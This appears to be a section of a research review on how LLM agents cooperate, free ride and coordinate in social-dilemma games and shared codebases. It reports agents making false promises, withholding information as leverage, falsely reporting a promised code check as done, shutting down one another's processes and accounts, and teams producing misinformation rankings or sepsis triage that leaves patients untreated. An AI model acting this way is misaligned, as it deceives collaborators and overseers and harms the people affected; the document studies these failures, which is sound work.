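The agents' notes support this reading. After one trial, a GPT-6 Luna agent recorded that it had eaten 39 apples without entering the river, and planned to rely on the others' cleaning. A teammate in the same trial had cleared 49 tiles and eaten nothing. A GPT-6 Sol agent that had cleared no waste wrote that its teammates should "handle most cleaning while I harvest". But one Claude Opus 5.5 agent described its role as clearing the light waste that its teammates' tools left behind. It also noted that harvesting late in the trial yielded more than further cleaning, so even this team gave some weight to private gain.

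Some of the free riding may have been a mistake. Each agent saw only its own apples, so after a good trial it could credit its harvesting and overlook the cleaning that had made the apples grow. If every agent on a team draws that lesson, they all end up with fewer apples. Early cleaning made a large difference. From the second trial on, Claude Opus 5.5 teams cleared or lightened an average of 37 tiles in the first 50 steps, compared with 21 for the next-best models. They ate their first apple around step 47, while no other team averaged earlier than step 74.

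Lack of ability also limited cleaning. In the first trial, Qwen3.5-4B teams took 324 steps on average to clear a single tile. Even later, they picked up about 21 parts for every working tool they made, although two are normally enough. A low cleaning total for this model is therefore weak evidence that it was unwilling to clean. Agents also didn't always carry out their plans. One GLM-5.3-Flash agent wrote a detailed plan to clean early in the next trial and then cleared nothing.

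### One cleaner among different models

Guo and colleagues also put five models in one team: Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Claude's share of the cleaning grew over the five trials, while DeepSeek and Qwen almost stopped cleaning. Claude kept cleaning even after noticing that one teammate never did. The team collected more apples than any single-model team except the all-Claude one. Claude earned far less than it had in a team of its own copies, and the models that cleaned least gained the most.

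The team did well by total harvest, but an owner who ranked its agents by apples collected would have replaced the one that kept the apples growing.

In the companion game, OpenHarvest, one agent's restraint could not make up for teammates who took too much, whereas a cleaner can make up for teammates who don't clean, at least for a while. The agents had nothing to clean, but an eaten apple grew back only if other apples still hung nearby, so eating too many could ruin the orchard, as overgrazing ruins the pasture in Hardin's example. Every team eventually stripped the orchard. Claude Opus 5.5 teams preserved it for much longer than the others by waiting for apples to regrow, but in the mixed team Claude's agent gave up waiting because its teammates ate whatever it spared. Agents could fire a beam that sent a rival away for 12 steps, and Claude's agent recorded that doing this once or twice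 to the worst offender had not stopped it.

### Messages and false promises

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, studied a text version with no map or tools to learn. In each of 30 rounds, four agents chose whether to harvest or clean, and the harvesters divided the apples equally. Waste grew by 8 units a round and each cleaner removed 4, so two of the four agents had to clean to stop it rising. Apples began to decline once waste passed 15 units and disappeared at 100. Every agent was a copy of Gemma 3 12B, a small model from 2025.

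The researchers gave each agent one of three personas. A neutral agent pursued its own long-run interest, a benevolent one cared about the others' payoffs as much as its own, and a deceptive one cared more about its own payoff and could mislead the others. In half of the conditions, each agent could send the group one sentence per round. The table gives the average payoff per round in groups where one member had a different persona from the rest.

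| Group | Messages | Odd member | Each of the other three | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One deceptive, three benevolent | No | 3.76 | 2.14 | 10.18 |
| | Yes | 7.13 | 1.38 | 11.27 |
| One deceptive, three neutral | No | 3.92 | 2.03 | 10.01 |
| | Yes | 7.87 | 1.21 | 11.50 |
| One neutral, three benevolent | No | 4.03 | 1.72 | 9.19 |
| | Yes | 1.50 | 2.39 | 8.67 |

When the agents could send messages, the deceptive agent earned more than five times as much as each of its teammates. In 43 percent of the rounds in which it harvested, it also sent a message pledging to clean. Its teammates responded to the messages by cleaning in 71 to 78 percent of rounds, up from 62 or 63 percent. This raised the average number of teammates cleaning per round from about 1.9, just short of the two needed, to between 2.1 and 2.3. The river improved and the group collected more apples in total, but each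 teammate earned less than in the same group without messages, and only the deceptive agent earned more.

The lie was easy to detect because every prompt listed what each agent had done in earlier rounds. But the other agents could punish the liar only by letting the river decay, which would have hurt them too. When Tirapongprasert and colleagues had the same model play a two-player prisoner's dilemma, a deceived partner could stop cooperating with the deceiver, and messages then favoured honest players. A log of who has done the upkeep may therefore achieve little unless someone can act on it, as the canal groups in Nepal did when they fined absentees.

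Messages didn't always help honest groups either. In groups of three benevolent agents and one neutral one, or the reverse, the group's total fell once the agents could talk. The researchers attribute this to too much cleaning, which left apples unpicked. For a group like this, a rota of two cleaners and two harvesters would be better than general encouragement to clean.

Larger models also break promises when they have something to gain. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave each of nine models a list of announced actions, including one attributed to that model, and asked what it would actually do. Across six games, including a public goods game and a volunteer's dilemma, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6 percent of scenarios. The rate ranged from 29 percent for Qwen3-30B to 68 percent for Gemini 3 Flash.

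In the volunteer's dilemma used by Shi and colleagues, a volunteer received nothing, anyone who relied on a volunteer received $1, and everyone lost $5 if nobody volunteered. If three agents have all announced that they will volunteer, each can gain $1 by backing out, and the group is no worse off as long as somebody keeps the promise. If all three back out, each loses $5. Averaged over the games, models broke their announcements 73 percent of the time when doing so was profitable and appeared harmless, compared with 38 percent when it was profitable but would clearly hurt the group. These rates probably overstate how often agents would break promises of their own, because the researchers assigned the announcements and told the models to maximize their payout.

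Models also differ in how well they use messages. In *M3-Bench*, a set of 24 social games, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that models built for long reasoning tended to score much higher for private reasoning than for what they said to others. In the public goods game, for instance, GPT-5 pro scored 93 for reasoning and 77 for communication. A second model assigned these scores, which don't measure how much the players contributed.

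### Rewards and punishments between models

In a 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues, people could choose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group without sanctions. Most eventually moved to the group with sanctions and contributed nearly everything. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with teams of seven language models in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025). The models were all much older than those in *OpenSocialJax*.

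In each of 15 rounds, each agent chose a group and decided how many of its own 20 units to contribute to a common project. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among the group's members. With all seven agents in one group, an agent lost about 0.77 units for each unit it contributed, while the group as a whole gained 0.6. Members of the group with sanctions could then spend a unit to give a teammate 1 unit or take away 3.

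Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 units on average, slightly more than the 18.3 people had contributed, and chose the group with sanctions almost every time. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model trained to work through a problem before answering, chose that group in 28 percent of cases and contributed 5.4 units. All the models used rewards more than punishments, whereas people had used punishments more.

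Rewards had an advantage because they only moved units from one agent to another, while each punishment destroyed four units in total. Those losses may explain why Llama teams earned slightly less than GPT-4o teams (46.8 versus 48.1 units per agent per round), although they contributed five units more. Without punishment, Llama's contributions should have produced about 51 units. Agents in a shared workspace would incur a similar loss if they spent time blocking one another's pull requests over minor lapses.

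The study offers mixed evidence for its title's suggestion that reasoning itself makes models less cooperative. Two early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, contributed 5 units or fewer in more than half of their decisions. But o3-mini's average contribution rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 units as the researchers raised its reasoning effort. The last figure comes from a single run.

Among newer models, reasoning before acting doesn't neatly separate those that specialize from those that free ride either. In *OpenSocialJax*, both models that appeared to specialize, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B, reasoned before acting. So did the two GPT-6 models that appeared to free ride, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash free rode with its reasoning switched off.

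### Training and the volunteer's dilemma

Differences between finished models are hard to interpret because their makers train them on different data and in different ways. In *COOPSHIFT*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) instead compared seven small models (1.7 to 8 billion parameters) with earlier versions of themselves. The base version was trained to predict text, the second was also trained on example answers, and the third was trained further on preferences or rewards.

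One of their seven games was a volunteer's dilemma for three copies of a model, repeated for 200 rounds. The table shows how often an agent volunteered when it could see up to 40 past rounds. The last column gives the rate predicted by the symmetric equilibrium for a single round, 1 − √(c/B) with three players.

| Cost as a share of the benefit | Base | After example answers | After preference or reward training | Equilibrium |
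|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 81% | 52% | 46% | 65% |
| 37.5% | 77% | 49% | 43% | 39% |
| 62.5% | 75% | 44% | 37% | 21% |
| 87.5% | 70% | 42% | 34% | 6% |

This tests the cost explanation more directly than Clean Up does, because the researchers varied the cost. As it rose sevenfold, volunteering among the fully trained models fell from 46 to 34 percent. Cost evidently mattered, but much less than it would to the players in Diekmann's game. At the lowest cost, these models volunteered less often than the equilibrium predicts, so something other than cost must have reduced volunteering. Most of the drop in volunteering from the base version had already occurred after training on example answers.

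Less volunteering can be better for the group, since one volunteer is enough. Suppose three players choose independently at the average rates in the table. At the lowest cost, nobody volunteers about 16 percent of the time among the fully trained models, compared with less than 1 percent among the base models, and the average player keeps 79 percent of the benefit instead of 89 percent. At the highest cost, the average player keeps slightly more among the fully trained models, 41 percent compared with 36, because the base models so often bear the cost of volunteering when someone else already has. These figures are rough because the models differ and players who react to one another's past choices don't choose independently.

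The trained models cooperated less when they could see more past rounds. Averaged over six games, extending the visible record from two rounds to 40 lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the base versions, 8 points after training on example answers and 11 points after the final training stage. Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent may stop cooperating after a partner defects, which gives the partner a reason to do the same. Agents in the Clean Up teams also cooperated less in response to their teammates, but they did so after noting that others were cleaning, rather than after a defection.

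Tests of a single decision can miss a drop in cooperation that appears in repeated play. In one-round volunteer's dilemmas, the fully trained models volunteered about 3 points more often than the versions trained only on example answers, but in repeated play they volunteered 7 points less often. In one model that the researchers followed through seven stages, later training on following instructions raised cooperation again, so the decline isn't inevitable.

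### Fixed habits and stated goals

Some newer models contribute a steady share regardless of the risk. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), six players started with 40 units each and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the group contributed less than 120 units in total, everyone lost their remaining units with probability p. Each player keeps 20 units for certain if all six contribute an equal share of 20, and an average of 40 × (1 − p) if nobody contributes, so contributing is better for the group only if p is above one half.

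Of the five models in the study, Grok 4.20 gave away nearly everything, and the other four contributed about an equal share at every risk above zero. At zero risk, when a contribution helped nobody, only GPT-5.6 Luna stopped contributing. Contributing out of habit can look like concern for the group when the group needs the contribution. In a repository, an agent with a similar habit might write as much documentation for a throwaway script as for the payment system.

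The wording of the goal had a large effect on some models. Huynh and colleagues told some agents that only their own final cash payoff mattered. At zero risk, this instruction reduced the average contribution from 18.0 to 0.3 units for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 19.9 to 1.4 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, but barely changed it for Grok 4.20. Several of the other games gave agents a similar instruction, so the prompt may have caused some of the selfishness seen in them.

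Mixed groups again behaved differently from groups of copies. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 10.5 units when grouped with five Grok agents that contributed generously, much as DeepSeek and Qwen left the cleaning to Claude. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always met the target, with each agent contributing exactly its share. But when a Qwen3-235B agent replaced one of the six, the group met the target in only 11 of 30 games, because the Qwen agent usually stopped contributing in the last round. A team that divides upkeep with no spare capacity can fail in the same way if one agent stops early.

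### What the rules settle in advance

Agents in all these games are told the payoffs, or at least what cleaning is for. Nobody tells the login agent in the shop that an end-to-end test will save its teammates 40 minutes each, or that a discount is wrong. It has to suspect a problem before it can decide whether looking for one is worth the effort. A coding agent's user may also expect it to leave the workspace in good order. The rates of free riding in these games are therefore poor estimates of how often coding agents skip upkeep.

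The samples are also small. Each *OpenSocialJax* team played on three configurations, Huynh and colleagues ran ten games per condition, and the Clean Up experiment with messages used one small model. Copies of a model may behave alike, so thousands of decisions can amount to far fewer independent observations.

The games mainly test whether agents neglect work that benefits others but leaves them worse off. They provide little evidence about measurement or scope, because cleaning was always on the list of actions and none of the experiments rewarded agents directly for it. Small changes to Clean Up could test both. To test measurement, researchers could train two copies of a model on the game, one with points for apples alone and one with points for clean water too. To test scope, they could ask one team to "collect apples" and another to "look after the orchard and collect apples", with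 the same scoring for both. They could also let agents clean without losing any harvesting time, which would rule out saving effort as the reason an agent left the river dirty.

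## Experiments with agents that share a goal: passing on information and merging work

In Clean Up, an agent that cleans the river gives up apples, so it has an obvious motive to neglect the work. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed that motive in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*. They put ten copies of a model in a simulated office for 20 rounds. Each task required four of 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget or a quarter's sales, and each agent started with a different set. On its turn, an agent could request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks as often as it liked. Sending carried no penalty, the sender kept its own copy, and a public directory showed who held what.

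The instructions told agents to cooperate and maximize the whole system's revenue. A finished task earned $10,000, credited to the agent that submitted it. An agent therefore neither earned nor lost anything for itself by answering a request.

Each agent had two tasks at a time. It could request the missing pieces in one round and submit both tasks in the next, so ten agents could finish about 10 × 2 × 20/2 = 200 tasks in a 20-round game. A simple program that always asked, answered and submitted without delay finished 204 on average. The table's first column of figures shows each model's output as a share of that maximum.

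| Model | Agents ask and answer | System asks, agents answer | Agents ask, system answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

The other two columns come from a test of why output fell short. In one version, the system requested every missing piece on the agents' behalf, so they only had to answer and submit. In the other, the system answered every request truthfully, so the agents only had to ask and submit. Gemini 2.5 Flash did well when it didn't have to ask, so its main weakness was asking. OpenAI's o3 did well only when it didn't have to answer, which Yadav and colleagues take as evidence that it withheld information.

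o3's private notes support that reading of its behavior. About 39 percent of them mentioned withholding or leverage, and one called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote no such notes. The game had no market, and o3 could get nothing from the group by bargaining that it couldn't get by asking. Sharing information only required a few extra words in a reply, so unless that was enough to deter o3, the effort involved can't explain this neglect.

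### A protocol, a bonus and hidden earnings

Yadav and colleagues then tried three remedies. One was an explicit protocol that told agents to request everything they needed, send whatever others requested and submit tasks as soon as they could. It changed no payoffs, yet GPT-5-mini's output rose from 79 to 157 tasks and DeepSeek-R1's from 94 to 166. A bonus worked better for o3, which finished 34 tasks without any remedy, 63 under the protocol and 100 when senders earned $1,000, a tenth of the value of a task, for each piece of information they sent.

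The protocol spells out what the assignment includes, and the bonus rewards helping, so the two remedies roughly correspond to the scope and measurement explanations. But the models don't divide neatly between those explanations. GPT-5-mini appeared to withhold information in the automation test, yet it gained more from the protocol than from the bonus. Even when sharing earned a bonus, o3 finished less than half of the possible tasks.

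The third remedy was to hide a board that listed every agent's earnings, in case it had encouraged agents to compete. GPT-5-mini's output rose by 49 percent and GPT-4.1-mini's more than doubled, though only to 25 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4's output fell by 15 percent, but it varied so much between runs that the drop may be due to chance. The researchers also removed public system messages and the agents' own earlier notes, so reduced competition may not be why some models improved.

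### Withholding or overload

Withholding help does not explain o3-mini's results well, though Yadav and colleagues count it among the models that chose not to help. In ordinary play, it answered 95 percent of its teammates' requests and finished 103 tasks. When the system made the requests, it finished about 35. An agent that answers nearly all its teammates' requests has no obvious reason to refuse the same requests from a program.

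o3-mini's answer rate fell modestly, to 77 percent. Each task needs four pieces, and if an agent must get all four from others and each request succeeds independently, the chance that they all arrive at the first attempt drops from 80 to 34 percent. However, o3-mini also submitted only 61 percent of the tasks for which it already had every piece, down from 95 percent. Submitting a task raises the agent's own earnings as well as the group's, so a wish to withhold can't explain why it didn't submit the rest.

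Overload could explain both changes. The system repeated its requests each round for whatever was still missing, so agents that fell behind faced old requests as well as new ones. Messages rose from about 4 to 23 per finished task, and from roughly 450 to 820 per game. Only 0.1 percent of o3-mini's private notes mentioned withholding or leverage, although the runs that produced those notes averaged just 27 tasks. The search used set phrases and could have missed other reasons.

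Overload may also explain some of the withholding attributed to o3. In ordinary play, o3 submitted only 45 percent of its ready tasks, but it submitted all of them when the system answered requests on its behalf.

The paper's figures for o3-mini also disagree. An appendix on the length of the game gives its ordinary answer rate as 70.5 percent, not 95. If the lower figure is right, o3-mini was no less willing to answer the system than its teammates. Showing each agent only a few requests per turn, with everything else unchanged, could settle the matter. If o3-mini's output recovered, the problem was that it couldn't handle the volume of requests, and a shorter queue would be a better remedy than a bonus. An owner might not need to know the cause, because o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini all passed 90 percent once a program did the sharing for them.

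Larger groups did somewhat worse relative to the maximum possible output. With 20 agents, the maximum was 400 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 73 percent of that and o3-mini 47 percent, while DeepSeek-R1 fell to 20 percent. Yadav and colleagues report a far steeper drop in the share of ready tasks that agents submitted. However, their figures for 20 agents equal total output divided by 400, so they seem to have compared two different measures.

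All eight models date from 2025, so these rates are a poor guide to current agents. The evidence that more capable models were no more cooperative is also weak. Output had a correlation of 0.16 with a general ranking of the models, but with eight models only a correlation above about 0.7 would have been statistically significant.

### Facts that nobody asks for

An agent can learn what its teammates don't know from their requests. In the online shop, the discount agent doesn't know that prices are now in cents, so it doesn't ask the refund agent about the change. The refund agent has to realize without being asked that others need to know.

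Groups of agents often fail to pool what each member knows. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), four copies of a model discussed two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then voted. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also had facts of its own that, once combined, should have led the group to the better one. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time. Groups of the other Claude models did so 17 to 36 percent of the time, although a single agent given all the facts was almost always right.

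To succeed, an agent had to recognize that its own fact mattered and argue for it against an apparent consensus, and the other agents had to believe it. These steps depend on ability, and Anthropic found that more capable models did better. To record the shop's switch from dollars to cents, an agent would only need to recognize that the switch mattered, since nobody in the shop is arguing for dollars.

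### Merging two agents' code

Agents that write code in parallel also have to combine it. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a count of 33,596 pull requests by coding agents, 79 percent of which were open at the same time as another agent's.

In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave two agents one feature each to add to the same open-source program, in 652 combinations. The agents worked in separate copies of the code and could message each other at any time. The researchers then merged the two changes and ran the tests for both features. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded 25 percent of the time, about half as often as one agent that built both features.

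Agents working in pairs spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. The messages reduced merge conflicts but didn't make the pairs more successful. The agents typically agreed on which lines each would edit but not on what the code in those lines should do. When an agent opened with a plan, the two agents' changes conflicted 29 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent otherwise.

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42 percent, an agent knew what its partner was doing but worked as if it didn't. In 32 percent, an agent broke a promise or made one that its partner couldn't verify. One agent, for example, promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported it done, but the merged code didn't contain it. In the remaining 26 percent, agents failed to communicate, for example by leaving a direct question unanswered. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents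 Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes an exchange in which one agent warned that a planned edit would cause a conflict, and its partner acknowledged the warning but made the edit anyway.

On 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four. Some of this drop would occur even without coordination problems if each added agent brings another feature that must work. If each feature succeeded independently, at the rate implied by the 68.6 percent for pairs, three features would all work 57 percent of the time and four 47 percent. The actual rates are clearly lower, so larger groups probably did have more trouble coordinating.

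Later results are more encouraging. On 47 of the CooperBench tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 26 times alone and 13 times in an ordinary pair, according to *Relic* (2026). Pairs that used the Relic system for organizing agents succeeded 28 times, so better organization made up for the whole loss. In *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests planning for agents with physical bodies, the average success rate fell from 49 percent with two agents to 43 percent with four, but the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed fairly stable.

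### When each agent sees only its own request

The five agents in the shop know only their own features. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of agents in the same position in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*. Each agent served a different developer, and on 85 tasks, the two developers' requests required changes to the same code. It was always possible to satisfy both requests, but the researchers kept only tasks for which simply combining their reference solutions, one for each request, failed.

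Claude Opus 4.8 was tested on part of this set, with these results:

| Arrangement | Both requests satisfied |
|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% |
| Two at once, aware of each other | 26% |
| Two at once, with messages | 20% |
| Two at once, each also given the other's request and told to solve both | 56% |

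Across the setups in which agents worked at the same time, 58 percent of the failures involved two changes that each passed their own tests but didn't work together, however they were merged. An owner who looked only at each agent's test results would have missed these failures.

The last row supports the scope explanation. Messages alone barely helped, but agents did almost as well as a single agent when they were given responsibility for both requests. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scope, because these agents also had information that the others would have had to ask for, and they used 2.7 times as many tokens as the single agent.

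Sometimes two agents agreed on a correct design and then each left the merging to the other. Game theorists would expect this in a volunteer's dilemma, but here neither agent stood to gain by waiting. Mediratta and colleagues don't report how often it happened. A simple rule such as "the second to finish merges" might prevent it.

Taking turns avoided most conflicts, but on tasks with conflicting code, the second agent overwrote much of the first one's work in 23 percent of hand-offs. When this happened, the first developer's request usually failed. Across all tasks, showing agents the history of earlier edits raised overwriting from 15 to 30 percent of hand-offs. In the transcripts, agents appeared to compare the earlier edits with their own request and take them for mistaken attempts at it. When they saw the same code without a history, they sometimes treated it as part of the program and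 built on it.

A log of who changed which line can do harm if it omits the reason for the change. For example, if the refund agent noted only that it had edited the price file, the discount agent might respond by changing the unit back to dollars.

Agents with incompatible instructions can disrupt each other's work, not just neglect it. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about one another. The agents mistook the resulting interference for sabotage and responded with scripts that shut down one another's processes and accounts. Almost all runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, but most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 did not. In many of the runs that ended in a truce, the agents removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a person to decide.

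### Claiming files

A simple way to prevent conflicts is to let an agent reserve a file before editing it. Cho and Lee (2026), in *AgentRoom*, explain why this matters more as a group grows. If N agents each pick one of K files at random, the chance that at least two pick the same one is

1 − (1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K)

With five files, this is 20 percent for two agents, 52 percent for three and 81 percent for four.

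Cho and Lee had agents build a financial ledger of at least 15 files in ten minutes. In the full AgentRoom system, two agents worked in one folder, saw each other's edits almost at once and had tools for claiming files and posting messages. The table shows the average quality of the results, which another model scored from 0 to 1.

| Arrangement | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
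| One agent | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Two agents, separate folders combined at the end | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Two agents, one folder | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Two agents, one folder, told to collaborate | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Two agents, full AgentRoom system | 0.67 | 0.66 |

Working in separate folders was worse than working alone, because the later version of a file silently replaced the earlier one. The benefit of claiming files is less certain. The tools for claims and messages added 0.08 for Sonnet, but with so few runs this could be chance. Haiku did just as well with only a shared folder. Cho and Lee's best-supported result is that pairs were less likely to give up. In 31 percent of runs, single agents abandoned the task after writing little more than one file, compared with 5 percent for pairs using AgentRoom.

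A claim in AgentRoom is only a request to teammates, since agents can still edit files they haven't claimed. Runs in which agents did so scored slightly higher on average (0.67 compared with 0.58). Cho and Lee examined six runs closely. In two, an agent fixed a bug in its teammate's file, and in three, an agent filled a gap that nobody had assigned. A strict lock would have blocked the bug fixes. A workspace owner therefore has to choose between fewer collisions and more freedom for agents to correct one another's mistakes, or provide a quick way to request access.

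The score fell to 0.55 with three Sonnet agents and 0.49 with four, although the number of passing tests was highest with three. The agents wrote those tests themselves, and the scores didn't cover security or how easy the code would be to maintain. So we can't tell whether claims led to better upkeep or only to a better first version.

### Swarms that build a game

Anthropic tried much larger groups, giving between 10 and 80 copies of a model 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them shared a forum and a repository. The researchers measured what fraction of pull requests the agents merged and how much they worked on the same files.

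In groups of 80, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but merged few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Agents running either model merged a much larger fraction in groups of ten. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their pull requests but rarely changed one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents had a high merge rate while also sharing a good deal of work.

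To measure code sharing, Anthropic calculated what proportion of a file other agents had written, then averaged this over all the files an agent had worked on, giving more weight to those it had mostly written itself. If p is the share of a file that the agent wrote, its score is

S = Σ p(1 − p) / Σ p

where both sums run over its files. An agent that wrote half of each of two files scores 0.5. One that wrote a whole file and a fifth of another scores 0.16/1.2, or about 0.13, and one that never shared a file scores zero.

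Dividing a program into parts with separate owners is ordinary good practice and avoids conflicts, so low sharing isn't neglect in itself. But this division also makes the merge rate a poor sign of whether anyone has maintained the connections between the parts. In the shop, the refund and discount agents could own separate files and merge every change without a conflict, and discounts would still be worth five cents. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) gives a similar example, in which one agent renames a field while another writes code that uses the old name. The paper proposes giving agents separate areas and merging changes to a shared format before the work of agents that rely on it.

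The sharing score can also miss useful upkeep. An agent that writes one file of its own and corrects a single line in a teammate's 100-line file scores about 0.01, even if that line had broken the shop. And because Anthropic reported the median agent's score, ten agents that only connected the others' work would hardly affect the result for a group of 80. A high score is also ambiguous, because agents that keep rewriting one another's code would get one too.

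Assigning roles to the agents changed little. One version of the instructions told them to form specific teams, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. Another made one agent chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. The games were bad in every version, with confusing screens and events that moved too fast or too slowly for a person to follow. Anthropic attributes this to the models' poor taste in games, which assigning roles can't improve. The published figures for merging and sharing are averages over all the versions, so roles could have had a modest effect on either that the averages don't show.

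Large groups do better when their members depend less on one another. Anthropic also had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws, gave them a forum for sharing what they learned, and told them to review one another's findings. The agents built tools and specialized in different kinds of flaw. In the parts of the code that independent agents also searched, the group found about as many flaws as the independent agents did for the same amount of computing, but mostly different ones. When one agent missed a flaw, the others could still do their work.

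### Copies that make the same choice

When 30 copies of one model started building the game at the same time, 18 of them created a branch with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents that could choose any project and talk to one another still mostly built either a program that draws realistic images by tracing rays of light or a compiler that can compile itself. The symmetric equilibrium of the volunteer's dilemma assumes that players choose independently, and such agents are far from independent.

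This similarity can cause agents to duplicate some upkeep and neglect the rest. Suppose a workspace has ten chores, each needing only one agent, and each of 30 agents picks one. If they choose independently and at random, an average of 0.4 chores go undone. But if 18 agents pick the same chore and the other 12 choose at random among the remaining nine, the average rises to about 2.2. The owner might not suspect that anything was missed, because they would still see plenty of cleaning.

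Copies can also overload a shared resource together, which is a problem of overuse, as on Hardin's pasture, rather than neglected upkeep. When Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that requested a slot up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and had 117 jobs accepted.

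Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, since they will have different histories and come from different companies. But using different models in one team doesn't reliably solve the problem. In Cho and Lee's ledger task, Sonnet scored 0.72 when paired with an OpenAI model and 0.54 with a Google one, in three runs each, compared with 0.67 for two Sonnet agents. A program that assigns each agent a different chore from a numbered list would be a simpler way to keep agents from choosing the same one than adding a second model.

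## Experiments with software teams: who checks the assembled product

An agent that builds a whole program can see how its parts affect the result, while a member of a team may see only its own part. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with other people's interests. In ten, agents wrote proposals for consulting clients, such as a bank that wanted to earn more from low-income borrowers who often pay late fees. In the other two, they wrote software to recommend news articles or to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

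Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents met the business goals better than a single agent on average, but scored worse on ethics. For the proposals, the ethics score measured how well the advice fitted the principles that Anthropic publishes for its models. For the software, it measured misinformation or missed sepsis cases. Single agents refused to write harmful proposals more often, but this explains only part of the gap. When Shen and colleagues excluded refusals, the gap narrowed from 2.92 to 2.27 points on a seven-point scale. People who rated 74 proposals without knowing who had written them also found the teams' proposals less ethical.

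In one run of a news recommendation task, a single agent penalized misinformation in its ranking formula, and 20 percent of its 50 recommendations were misinformation. For a team given the same task, the figure was 88 percent. One team member's README, the file that introduces a program to its users, listed minimizing misinformation as a goal, but another member's code ranked articles higher the more likely they were to be false. The coders shared a codebase, so any of them could have found the contradiction by running the program and comparing its list with the README.

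These teams required a colleague to approve every piece of work, but reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve it without checking whether it conflicted with their own work. In one run, an agent that had written a more balanced algorithm approved a colleague's strategy for maximizing misinformation.

Other models didn't always show the gap. With Opus 4.5, the difference in ethics scores (now on a scale from 0 to 1) shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consulting tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 on the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.14 on the news task. Shen and colleagues found no overall gap for GPT-4.1, whose single agents also scored low on ethics, or for GPT-5-mini, whose agents often failed to send properly formatted emails.

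### A manager, eight coders and a sepsis program

Srinivasan and colleagues used five Claude models and the same two software tasks to look for the cause of the gap. In their teams, a manager divided the job into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coders. Everyone could run commands in the shared workspace, but only the coders could edit files. In the plain version, the agents couldn't send messages, so the manager coordinated the coders only through the instructions for each module.

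For the sepsis task, agents received 400 labelled patient records and wrote a program to decide whether to treat each patient or send them home. Treatment cost $4,000, sending a patient home cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to treat at least 95 percent of patients with sepsis, a share called its sensitivity, at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

No program could both stay within budget and reach 95 percent sensitivity. In the test set of 100 patients, 28 had sepsis, and an average budget of $1,000 per patient is enough to treat only 14, which limits sensitivity to 50 percent. To reach 95 percent, a program must treat at least 27 patients, which raises the average cost to at least $1,445. The agents knew both goals and had to choose which one to miss.

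Teams sacrificed patients more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, a team's sensitivity was about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's, or 16 to 17 more untreated patients out of 28. The drop was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five on the news task, so more capable models don't always make worse teams.

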